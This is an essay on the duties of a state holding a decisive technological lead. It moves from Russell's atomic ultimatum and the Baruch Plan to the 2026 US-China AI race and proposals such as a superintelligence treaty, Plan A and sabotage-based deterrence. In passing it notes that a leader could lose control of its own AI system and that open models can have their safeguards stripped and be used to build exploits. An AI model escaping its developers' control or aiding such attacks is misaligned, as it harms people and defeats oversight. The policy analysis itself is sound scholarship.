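The British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should use its monopoly, while it lasted, to force international control on the Soviet Union, though he did not think that power gave anyone a right to rule. He reasoned that the Soviet Union would soon have its own bomb, and that a war with atomic bombs on both sides would eventually follow and ruin civilisation. He believed that only a world authority with its own armed forces could prevent this, and that Moscow was unlikely to accept one without pressure, which would work only while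 one side had all the bombs.

Russell made the case many times, and not always in the same way. The quotations are in two studies by philosophers, Perkins's *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (1994) and Blitz's *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*

- **October 1945:** In the magazine *Cavalcade*, Russell proposed a confederation of nations that the Soviet Union would have time to consider joining. If it refused, he wrote, a pretext for war "would not be difficult to find".
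- **Summer 1946:** In the journal *Polemic*, he wrote that yielding to every Russian demand would repeat the appeasement of Hitler, which he had once supported. BRACERS's *Record Detail for 121383*, an entry in a catalogue of his letters, records that five American periodicals refused the article before the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed it.
- **December 1947:** He told the Royal Empire Society in London that a strong alliance should invite Russia to join and add that "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you". He was inclined to think Russia would agree.
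- **January 1948:** He called it "highly probable" that the Soviet government would give way. If it did not, a war in the next year or two might be short enough to avoid "utter ruin".
- **March 1948:** After the communist takeover in Czechoslovakia he still recommended the threat, but offered no opinion on whether it would work.
- **May 1948:** In a private letter to Walter Marseille, an American, he wrote: "I do not think the Russians will yield without war."
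- **November 1948:** At Westminster School in London he said that if Russia's aggressive policy continued there were three possibilities: war before Russia had the bomb, war after it, or submission. He thought the choice between the two wars was clear.

Russell's argument needed a sharp difference between a war in which only one side had atomic bombs and a war in which both did. N.Z.P.A.'s *Single World Authority Only Possible Means of Preventing Atomic War*, a report of his December 1947 address, blurs that difference. It quotes him as saying that another world war in which either side had the bomb would probably end all life. If he said this, he was recommending a risk of the outcome he feared, but the reporter may have misunderstood him.

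Some of Russell's listeners thought he wanted to bomb Russia at once rather than threaten to. Nigel Lawson, later Britain's finance minister, was a pupil at Westminster School and remembered Russell calling for a nuclear attack before the Soviet Union had the bomb. Nicholas Griffin, who edited Russell's letters, replied that Lawson had forgotten that Russell's call was conditional on Russian policy.

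Perkins distinguishes between wanting to attack without conditions, wanting to issue an ultimatum that one expects to work, and wanting to issue one that one expects to fail. He finds that Russell's public position from 1945 to 1947 was the second, and that Russell clearly backed the third only in the letter to Marseille. Blitz thinks that even "conditional preventive war" is the wrong name for Russell's policy, because its aim was to prevent a war. He compares Russell to a police officer who warns a suspect about the death penalty to get a confession. Blitz's example of someone who did want an attack is the mathematician John von Neumann, who reportedly said that if others wanted to bomb the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today.

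Blitz makes Russell's policy sound milder than it was. Perkins points out in *Russell and Preventive War*, a reply to Blitz, that the penalty for a Soviet refusal was a war that the West would start. Russell admitted in 1959 that he had meant to carry out the threat, saying that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". Perkins is also right that Russell's expectations matter morally, because someone who issues an ultimatum believing that the other side will refuse it is in practice recommending the war.

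Lackey doubts that the distinction between threat and attack helps Russell much, because the ultimatum required the Soviet Union to give up its sovereignty. Perkins answers that the Soviet Union would have lost only the right to arm itself and make war, and could have kept its socialist system. But few governments would have considered the loss of that right minor.

Lackey mainly objects that Russell had the military facts wrong. The United States had no more than fifty bombs in 1948 and could not rely on delivering them. In a 1947 exercise, nearly half of its strategic bombers failed to take off, and in a mock night raid on Dayton, Ohio, in 1948, none completed its mission as planned. A 1949 report concluded that even a hundred accurate atomic bombs would not stop the Red Army from moving west. Lackey thought a war would have killed great numbers of Russian civilians and ended with Soviet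 troops occupying Western Europe, the result Russell most wanted to avoid.

The facts matter because Russell was weighing the harm of an early war against the harm of a later one. Suppose a war in 1948 would have killed 10 million people and ruled out a later war that would have killed 100 million. The early war would have been the lesser evil if the chance of the later one was otherwise above 10 percent, which is not an absurd figure. But if the early war would have killed 30 million and only halved the chance of the later one, that chance would otherwise have had to be above 60 percent. No such war has happened since 1949, which is evidence against the view that war was nearly certain, though it doesn't prove the chance was low.

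Other critics disputed the tactics. George Kennan, the American diplomat who proposed containing Soviet power, wrote in 1947 that threats could force Moscow into a position where it could not back down, even if doing so was sensible. Albert Einstein, who agreed with Russell about world government, wanted to invite the Soviet Union and, if it refused, start without it while leaving it free to join later. NSC-68, an American policy paper of April 1950, rejected a surprise attack as "morally corrosive" and doubted that a victory would make it easier to build a good international order. Bone reports that in November the Cambridge University Labour Club, a socialist student group, voted 28 to 8 to condemn Russell's recent statements about preventive war.

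Russell himself had a better idea. Perkins notes that towards the end of the October 1945 *Cavalcade* article, he suggested that the United States might keep its monopoly for now and protect any country that agreed not to make bombs. This is close to what happened after 1949, when American alliances gave several rich countries a reason not to build their own bombs.

### What the arguments support together

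The table sets out what each argument asks of a sole possessor.

| Argument | Telling others | Restraint in making and using the weapon | An offer with a real cost | Self-binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Yes, about the danger | Yes | Yes, if it reduces the danger | Yes, if it reduces the danger |
| Domination | Yes | Helpful but not enough | Yes | Yes, above all |
| Trusteeship | Yes, with accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
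| Citizens first | If it does not help an attacker | If it leaves citizens safe | If the cost to citizens is small | If it leaves citizens safe |
| Hobbes | No clear rule | If others do the same | Yes, on equal terms | In small steps |
| Russell | Yes, as an ultimatum | No | Terms backed by force | Only under a world government |

All of them except Russell allow a possessor to tell others what it has, refrain from threats, and offer to give something up. The possessor does not have to publish the weapon's design, and Bohr and Stimson never asked the United States to do so. Restraint would have meant not trying to use the bomb as leverage in other negotiations and making no more bombs than safety required. The production halt that Bush and Groves suggested in November 1945 would have been a sacrifice for the United States and would have slightly limited its own freedom of action.

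The arguments conflict over the Soviet atomic test of August 1949. Someone worried only about domination might welcome it because it made the Soviet Union much harder to dominate, but someone worried only about risk would regret it because it made an atomic war between two armed states possible. I think regret is the better reaction, because most of the world gained nothing from the test, and fifty or so other states now had two unchecked powers to fear.

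The arguments also conflict over who should move first. If the monopoly wrongs other states, the possessor should act without waiting for anything in return, but Hobbes and the duty to citizens both forbid a first step that leaves the country exposed. Halting production satisfies both sides, while destroying the bombs in return for a promise does not. The arguments from trusteeship and risk conflict over how much the possessor should disclose. Other governments could fairly ask how many bombs their trustee held, but a full account of how it made them would have helped the next country to build one.

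### What makes an offer one in good faith

International courts have ruled on what negotiating in good faith requires. In a 1969 judgment on the North Sea seabed, the International Court of Justice held that talks are not meaningful if a party insists on its own position without considering any change to it. In 1957, a tribunal judging a dispute between France and Spain over the water of a mountain lake listed other signs of bad faith, including unjustified delay and a systematic refusal to consider the other side's proposals.

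These standards are useful but too easy for a sole possessor to meet. It can sit through years of talks, adjust its wording and keep building, since time is on its side for as long as the monopoly lasts. A stricter test needs four questions:

- Would the possessor carry out its own terms if the other side accepted them tomorrow?
- Would the other side be at least as safe at each stage as if it had refused?
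- Has the possessor already done something that it would not do if it meant to keep the monopoly?
- Does it change its terms when it hears a good objection?

The list leaves out whether the possessor expects a refusal, because a government can expect one and still hope to be wrong. Choosing terms in order to get a refusal, however, would show bad faith.

Stimson's plan of September 1945 does well on this test. The United States would have stopped producing bombs and locked up those it had if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed, although without inspectors the plan would not have kept the Americans safe. Baruch's offer does less well. The United States would probably have carried it out, and Baruch did narrow his demand on the veto. But for the first years of the agreement, accepting would have left the Soviet Union less safe than refusing. The United States also made no sacrifice in advance,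 and instead tested two bombs at Bikini.

The Gromyko Plan has more faults. It asked the Americans to destroy their bombs without any way to check Soviet compliance, while Stalin was building his own bomb as fast as he could. To its credit, the Soviet side improved its terms on inspection in 1947.

In May 2026, the nuclear-weapon states objected to a call to begin the negotiations promised in Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which made it harder to describe their promise as one of good faith.

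### An offer that the other side will probably refuse

Stalin would probably have refused any American offer in 1946, but an offer can be worth making even if it is unlikely to be accepted.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an agreement that holds is worth 100 points to the state offering it, having no agreement is worth zero, and an agreement on which the other side cheats undetected is worth minus 100. If the chance of such cheating is 10 percent, acceptance is worth 90 minus 10, or 80 points. The state may also have to give something up before it gets an answer, for example by not making bombs during the talks, and it loses this even if the other side refuses. Dividing that loss by the value of acceptance gives the lowest chance of acceptance at which the offer is still worth making.

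| Offer | Cost before an answer | Chance of cheating | Value if accepted | Lowest chance of acceptance worth trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch's terms, while still making bombs | 0 | 10% | 80 | Any chance at all |
| Baruch's terms, with no bomb-making during the talks | 2 | 10% | 80 | 2.5% |
| The same halt, and earlier disposal of the bombs | 2 | 25% | 50 | 4% |
| The same again, with existing bombs locked up during the talks | 10 | 25% | 50 | 20% |
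| Gromyko's terms, with no inspectors | 0 | 50% | 0 | None |

For an American official in 1946 who thought there was a one in twenty chance that Moscow would accept, it was worth halting production and offering to dispose of the bombs earlier, but not locking up the existing bombs before Moscow had agreed to anything.

Two things lower these thresholds. First, a refusal can reveal what the other side really objects to. If that knowledge is worth 1 point, the threshold for the halt with earlier disposal falls from 4 percent to about 2 percent. Second, the table includes only the offering state's own gains. If that state also gives some weight to everyone else's safety, and this adds 25 points to the value of acceptance, the threshold for locking up the bombs falls from 20 percent to about 13 percent.

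The thresholds are much more sensitive to the damage that cheating would do. If an undetected Soviet bomb would have done 400 points of damage to the United States instead of 100, the halt with earlier disposal would be worth minus 25 if Moscow accepted it, and the offer would not be justified however likely acceptance was. Some of the officers who advised Baruch held something like this view, since they doubted that a world without bombs would be safer. For them, the danger of a generous offer was that Stalin might accept it, so his likely refusal was no reason against making it.

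So a state still owes an offer that will probably be refused, provided that acceptance would leave its own people safe and that it gives up little by asking. If the state itself expects to be better off making the offer, its duty to its citizens is no reason to withhold it. The obligation weakens with time. After the blockade of Berlin, an American official could reasonably have put the chance of Soviet acceptance below 4 percent, and the United States would then have been free to start making bombs again. It would still have owed other states an honest account of the danger and a promise not to use the monopoly for threats, because neither obligation depended on Moscow's answer.

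## How far a state leading in AI resembles the United States of 1946

No state has a monopoly in AI like the one the United States had on the atomic bomb in 1946, when it offered to put atomic energy under international control. American companies build the best models, but Chinese companies build models almost as good some months later and let anyone download most of them. Estimates of the size of the American lead vary with the method.

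### The size of the lead in late 2026

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model that has held the top score since 2023 came from the United States. China's lag is the time it takes to match an American score.

Other researchers compare open-weight models with closed ones. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can run and alter it. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer. Chinese companies publish the weights of most of their best models, so this comparison is often used as a proxy for the one between countries. Edwards and Emberson (2026) used the same index to compare open and closed models in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*.

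In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute reported how well two Chinese open models could hack. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the stronger one, GLM-5.2, did as well on 70 short tasks as an American model released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar comparison from October, with a newer Chinese model.

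| Measure | Date | Lag | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI index, Chinese and American models | 2023 to 2026 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Models that companies have not released |
| Edwards and Emberson, open and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Chinese models with unpublished weights |
| AISI hacking tests | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | All other skills, and networks that people are actively defending |
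| Epoch AI hacking index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | All other skills |

AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released in most of 2025, so the July result looked like China catching up. But GLM-5.2 had matched American models released in February 2026 or earlier. In April two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, and AISI did not predict that open models would repeat them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, in which the best open model yet was still far behind. In late November the trade publication Tom's Hardware projected in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could grow to nine months.

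Other reports give the gap as a percentage, which can be small even when the lag is months. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) cites a figure of 2.7 percent from Stanford University's annual AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3 percent. Edwards and Emberson found a gap of 8 points on an index where the best models score around 150. That gap, about 5 percent, was as large as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

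The published lags probably understate the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months before releasing them. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, compared with private tests. A fair estimate of the lead for late 2026 is six to nine months, whereas the American atomic monopoly lasted more than four years.

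### Chips as the new uranium

The American lead in compute, the computing power used to train and run models, is much larger. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. That alone should put China about 13 months behind, but the institute thinks Chinese companies make up about half of this gap by distillation, which means asking a stronger model millions of questions and training their own model to imitate the answers.

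A rough calculation gives a similar result. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how fast the compute needed to match an existing model is falling, and its author expects it to fall by a factor of about 20 over the next year. At that rate, a laboratory with a sixteenth of the leader's compute could match today's best model in about 11 months. At the 60-fold rate in the title, it would take about 8. Even a large advantage in compute would therefore give a lead of only months.

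The United States tries to protect its advantage in AI computing power much as General Groves tried to corner the world's uranium. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, partly because the American and Dutch governments bar the only maker of the most advanced chip-making machines from selling them to China. Even so, American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally and smuggle others, but mostly they rent chips in other countries.

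A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close the rental route. It requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts that limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), linked data centres count as one, so a company cannot avoid the limit by spreading its chips among them. Nobody yet knows how well the rule will work.

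Groves's attempt to corner the world's uranium failed because the Soviet Union found and used poorer ore. China cannot so easily find substitutes for the best chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that China cannot make enough of its own to matter by 2027, though control of the chips that lasted until then would still be shorter than the control of uranium Groves hoped for.

### Why a lead of months might become decisive

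If AI systems can do AI research, the country with the best systems may widen its lead over the others. The outcome depends on whether AI speeds up research once or keeps speeding it up.

Suppose the leader is seven months ahead when its models become good enough to double the pace of its research. The follower reaches the same point seven months later and doubles its pace too. The table uses invented figures to show the gap, measured in months of work at the old pace. In the last column, the pace doubles again after every further 12 months' worth of progress.

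| Months since the leader's speed-up began | No speed-up | One doubling | Repeated doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 7 | 7 | 14 | 16 |
| 9 | 7 | 14 | 20 |
| 10.5 | 7 | 14 | 29 |

After the pace of research doubles once, the gap measured in work is twice as large, but the follower is still only seven months behind because it now works at twice the old pace too. If the pace keeps doubling, the follower never catches up, and the leader could have something close to a monopoly within a year of the first speed-up. Real research would hit limits that the table leaves out, since experiments need chips and take time.

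Some evidence from 2026 supports the idea. AI research is mostly software work, as ChinaTalk points out, so a model that writes and tests programs on its own can help build its successor. The jumps AISI saw in April are what a speed-up might look like to outsiders. The pace of progress on the Epoch AI index has already risen once, from 6 points a year to 14, after the first reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before answering) appeared in September 2024.

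But the index has risen in a straight line since then, and repeated doubling should have made it curve upwards. This isn't conclusive, because nobody knows how index points relate to research output, and the index covers only released models. According to ChinaTalk, programming is also the skill in which China has copied the most and come closest to the United States, so a speed-up might reach the follower quickly. The evidence fits a single speed-up better than a repeated one, but it is still too weak for any government to rule out the last column.

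### The differences and what each one changes

In 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe listed seven ways AI is a poor match for atomic technology. Most still hold. Some make the leading state's position less like that of the United States in 1946, and others make the problems of 1946 worse.

The United States government owned its bombs and the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that Baruch offered to an international authority. Private companies own the leading American models, and a president could not hand them over without the companies' consent or a new law. American companies also have their own interests. 80,000 Hours reports that Oracle agreed to rent top chips to the Chinese company Tencent, and that Jensen Huang argued for selling China more chips while he ran Nvidia. Groves did not have to worry that DuPont would sell plutonium to Moscow. Private ownership makes an American promise harder to keep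 and therefore harder to believe. It also makes the lead less threatening, because several competing companies hold it and sell the use of their models abroad. That reassurance would disappear if the government took over the models.

Knowledge also spreads faster now. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a leading model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. A finished model is a file, and once a company publishes its weights, nobody can recall them or stop users from removing the safeguards. Epoch AI found that the open model GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at about $1,000 each. Someone who copies a model needs only enough chips to run it, whereas a government that seized an atomic plant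 would still have had to build its bombs. Rapid spread makes a lasting monopoly less likely, but it means an agreement between two governments would not contain the danger.

Training a model leaves no trace like the blast and fallout of a bomb test, but this difference matters less than it seems, because a test reveals a programme only at its end, as the Americans found when they detected the first Soviet test in 1949. Large clusters of chips need buildings and a great deal of electricity, so they are probably no harder to find than a secret plant was in the 1940s. It is harder to find out who is using the chips and for what. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on chips they had rented there and carry it home.

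In 1946 the civilian benefits of atomic energy were mostly promises, whereas well over 700 million people already use ChatGPT every week, according to 80,000 Hours. A state leading in AI therefore has far more to share than the United States had, but it also gives up more by accepting any limit, and denying chips to another country holds back that country's economy as well as its weapons. It is also very hard to separate safe activities from dangerous ones in AI, as Lilienthal's consultants did for atomic energy, because a model that finds security holes to repair them can also find them for an attacker.

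Atomic arsenals have a natural stopping point, because a state that can destroy its enemy even after being attacked gains little from more bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe see no such point in AI, and without one neither side can decide that it has enough. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would let the United States slow down safely, and nobody had a clear answer. She concluded from American policy that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". The lack of a stopping point makes a state leading in AI more frightening to others than the United States was in 1946, and more reluctant to stop.

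Finally, the leader might lose control of its own system. An atomic bomb does nothing until somebody sets it off, but AI systems are complex and adapt, so Zaidi and Dafoe expect accidents with them to be harder to manage. A government that fears its own technology has a selfish reason for restraint that Truman lacked, and its rival has a reason to want the leader's safety work to succeed. Competition weakens both reasons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) covers a work that models a race in which spending on safety can increase the danger, because it encourages the racers to deploy less mature systems sooner. The danger is greatest when the racers are closely matched, as the United States and China are.

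### Scholars for and against the comparison

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The critics she cites make most of the points on Zaidi and Dafoe's list. They emphasise that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, while a nuclear weapon is one narrow kind of device. They add that governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas in 1946 they had all seen what happened to Hiroshima.

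Few who defend the comparison deny these differences. Mauricio Baker argues that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking nuclear treaties has been, if governments focus on chips and prepare the methods early. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapt nuclear deterrence to AI, proposing that rival powers could each deter the other from seizing sole control of a superhuman AI by threatening to sabotage the project. Emery-Xu and colleagues revive the idea behind the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and argue that new technologies may need solutions as ambitious as those proposed in 1946.

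Hatz sides with the defenders, but on different grounds. She finds that researchers use the comparison for three purposes that do not require AI to be much like the bomb:

- to borrow concepts such as deterrence
- to learn what not to do
- to make radical proposals respectable enough to discuss

Her second point is the strongest, since learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful in itself. The third is weaker, because a famous precedent can make a bad proposal respectable too. The number of works in her review is also weak evidence of who is right. She left out works that discussed the comparison without recommending any policy, and several of the critics she cites published in magazines instead.

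Comparisons with 1946 can also oversimplify the history. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. They infer that rivals will consider an AI agreement unfair if it locks in one country's lead. This warning is sensible and fits the Soviet refusal of 1946. But the Soviet Union kept refusing after the terms had softened, while the inspection of undeclared sites was still in dispute. A fair offer on AI could fail in the same way if neither side could check for hidden work.

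As critics of the comparison argue, no institution of the 1940s would work for AI without large changes. But the bargaining problem is similar, as its defenders argue, because the leading state still has to decide what to offer while its lead lasts, without knowing how long that will be.

### The duties of a leader without a monopoly

The duty to tell others about the danger also applies to a state leading in AI, and it matters more than it did in 1946. A leader in AI sees a dangerous ability months before it spreads. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, but they can use that time only if they know what is coming. Truman's officials knew what was in their own laboratories. Today companies hold that knowledge, so the state needs an honest account from them before it can give one to others.

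A state can also refrain from threats without holding a monopoly. Chip controls are a difficult case because they can keep a dangerous ability from spreading but can also be used to extract unrelated concessions. China's foreign ministry responded to the November rule by accusing Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security". The controls are easier to defend if the government says what danger they address and what conditions would end them.

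A state leading in AI still has a duty to make an offer that requires real sacrifice, but it has less to offer than the United States had in 1946. It cannot promise that the dangerous technology will not exist, since China could build it some months later. It can offer only to restrain itself and to help verify that others do the same, and China owes much the same in return. Companies that publish the weights of models able to attack computer networks endanger people everywhere who never agreed to the risk, even if those companies are in second place.

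A leading state risks more by binding itself today than it did in 1946, when no rival was close to a bomb. The United States could lose its lead if it stopped AI development for seven months and China did not. The loss would probably be smaller than that, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models that they would slow down too. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down to some extent and probably stay ahead. A state's duty to its own citizens therefore allows some restraint without an agreement, but less than it allowed Truman.

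Most other countries are in a position closer to that of 1946. The November rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which the United States considers likely places for chips to be diverted to China. These countries do not lead in AI and need American permission to buy the best chips. The United States has a rival in China, but it is close to being a sole possessor in its dealings with Brazil, and it owes Brazil nearly everything that a sole possessor would.

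## What a state leading in AI could offer

Between March 2025 and September 2026, three groups of researchers and the head of one AI company proposed ways for the leading state to deal with its rivals. The proposals range from a joint ban on training stronger models to a warning that a bid for monopoly will end in sabotage. The questions raised by the Baruch Plan also apply to all of them: what the leader gives up, what it asks for, in what order, how others check compliance, and what happens to a state that cheats.

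### A ban on training stronger models

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a complete draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. They write that many experts see around a 10 percent chance of future AI causing human extinction, and argue that no government should accept that risk. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops AI from becoming more capable until researchers know how to control it, which might take decades.

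The draft limits the computation that goes into training a model, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times that.
- Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who also check the code.
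- Anyone may train smaller models without asking.

People could keep using existing models. But within 120 days, every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to be in a building that its government has declared to the coalition. Owners would keep their chips, and inspectors would count them and track new ones from the factory. An undeclared cluster would violate the treaty whatever its owner intended, as a national uranium mine would have under the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

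Limits on computing power would not work for long by themselves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability by two thirds each year. At that rate, after four years 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 81 times as much today. They would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable. To enforce the ban, inspectors would interview researchers (Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 at the top companies), and governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers. The research ban would be the hardest part to check, because a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach unnoticed.

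A government that cheated would first face sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, other members could sabotage its data centres, seize its chips or bomb them, and the rest would promise not to treat this as aggression. Leaving would be much harder than under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A member would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters before it left.

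Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would each hold a veto in the governing council. Surprise inspections would need the council's consent, so either country could block one on its own territory. This veto is more dangerous than the one over punishment that Baruch opposed. The draft allows each country to act on its own intelligence without the council's permission, but a suspicious rival would still have few options between waiting and attacking.

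Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty "cedes the U.S. technological lead" and that neither government currently wants it. They suggest reaching it in stages. The two governments would begin by jointly promising not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on hospitals and power grids. They would then make yearly confidential reports and give advance notice of large training runs, and after that test inspection methods. Only then would they limit training. Disclosure would be more evenly shared than in Baruch's plan, but the leader could still keep extending its advantage while its rival disclosed information.

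### Slowing down together and publishing the research

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed a policy called Plan A in *AI 2040*, a year-by-year story by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four others. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing. They slow AI down without freezing it, and put off superintelligence until 2040.

*Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor to the project, lists the plan's steps in order. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, then find the existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side's auditors can enter. Training stops for about six months in 2029. It resumes under a limit on model capability, which both countries raise at the same rate until AI matches the best human experts in the mid-2030s. Both then pause again and use those systems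 to work out how to control stronger ones.

Under "total research transparency", the United States would give up the secrecy of its companies' methods. AI companies would publish their algorithms, code and experiments almost immediately, withholding only the finished models and some of the data. Dozens of companies in several countries could then catch up. Larsen and his colleagues think China would agree because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie.

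The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* acknowledges that publication would also help secret projects. It very roughly estimates that 67 percent of progress in algorithms would leak under full publication, 47 percent if only auditors' reports and the researchers themselves left the site, and 14 percent if nobody could leave. The plan still favors publication because it treats bad regulation as a greater concern than secret projects, and outsiders can spot bad regulation only if they see the evidence.

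To keep the models from leaking, the data centres would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte a second. At that speed a one-terabyte model file could still get out in 12 days, so the limit works only alongside the public log of everything that leaves.

A state leading in AI could offer a deal that lets each side destroy the other's computing power if the deal breaks down. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, describes two ways to arrange this. Each country's rival could hold switches that disable its chips, or each country could build its new data centres abroad, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where they could be attacked without killing anyone or starting a world war.

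Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Mongolia and Canada have wishes of their own, and that vulnerable data centres tempt each side to strike first. He contrasts data centres with nuclear missiles, which keep the peace partly because enough of them would survive an attack to be used in retaliation. Data centres can't be used to retaliate, and a government that expects to lose its own has a reason to act on a false alarm. Switches are safer than bombs in this respect, but only if neither side can trip them by mistake.

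A critic on the forum LessWrong argues in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that the plan details how each government would watch the other and threaten its chips, but includes almost nothing on how the two would make joint decisions. They would have to agree every few months on how high to raise the ceiling. In the UNAEC, two governments that both accepted inspection in principle spent a year unable to agree on what inspectors could see.

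### A warning about monopoly

The third group expects no treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, adapts nuclear deterrence to AI. Rivals could respond to a bid for sole control by secretly sabotaging a training run or, at the extreme, bombing a data centre. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and believe it already describes relations between the AI powers. Hatz notes that they also want the United States to compete harder in AI and to keep dangerous systems from rogue actors.

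On this view, the leader gives up only its hope of monopoly and asks its rivals to do the same. Each side uses its own spies to check that the others comply. The Soviet Union had no practical way to stop production at Oak Ridge in 1946, but China could plausibly damage an American data centre, so a leader that races for sole control of AI may fail to get it and also start a war.

The threat of sabotage is a much less clear policy than nuclear deterrence, because a nuclear attack is easy to recognise and nobody has agreed which AI project would justify sabotage. Sabotage also only delays a project. Both treaty proposals include the same threat but attach it to written rules, so a government can at least know what it must not do.

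### Pacing by the companies

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, "is starting to happen across the industry". ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) lists the three steps he proposes. Companies would first let outside evaluators work inside them, then the industry would coordinate its pace, and finally governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

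This was a small self-imposed limit of the kind Truman's government avoided in 1946, and a competitor copied it. However, Anthropic gains if its rivals slow down, and a company can drop a voluntary promise without breaking the law. Still, the idea also has support below the executive level. According to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, a 2026 report from the Institute for Progress, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government in July to build the capacity to control the pace of automated research through international coordination.

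| Proposal | What the leader gives up | What it asks of others | How others check | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Its lead, and all larger training runs | The same | Chip counts, inspectors, interviews, spies | Sanctions, then sabotage or strikes |
| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | Its companies' secret methods | The same, and a shared ceiling | Auditors in data centres, published research | Each side disables the other's chips |
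| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Any bid for monopoly | The same | Each side's spies | Sabotage |
| Amodei's pacing | Some secrecy, then some speed | Matching steps by companies, then states | Evaluators inside companies | Nothing, unless governments add a penalty |

### What governments have done

American policy is to stay ahead in AI. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a national strategy that President Trump announced on the first day of his second term and the plan that followed in July 2025, *Winning the Race*. The plan aims to speed up the adoption of AI and greatly expand computing power. At the United Nations in September 2026, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

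Three days later his government announced talks with China. According to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the two countries agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on regular discussions, with the next due by November. Washington called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The agreement sets no limits, but it is the kind of direct approach that Stimson wanted in 1945 and Byrnes avoided.

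The American rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies took effect eight weeks after the announcement, on the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The rule may well be justified, but it gives China the same reason to doubt American intentions that the Soviet Union had when the United States tested atomic bombs at Bikini during the talks on giving them up.

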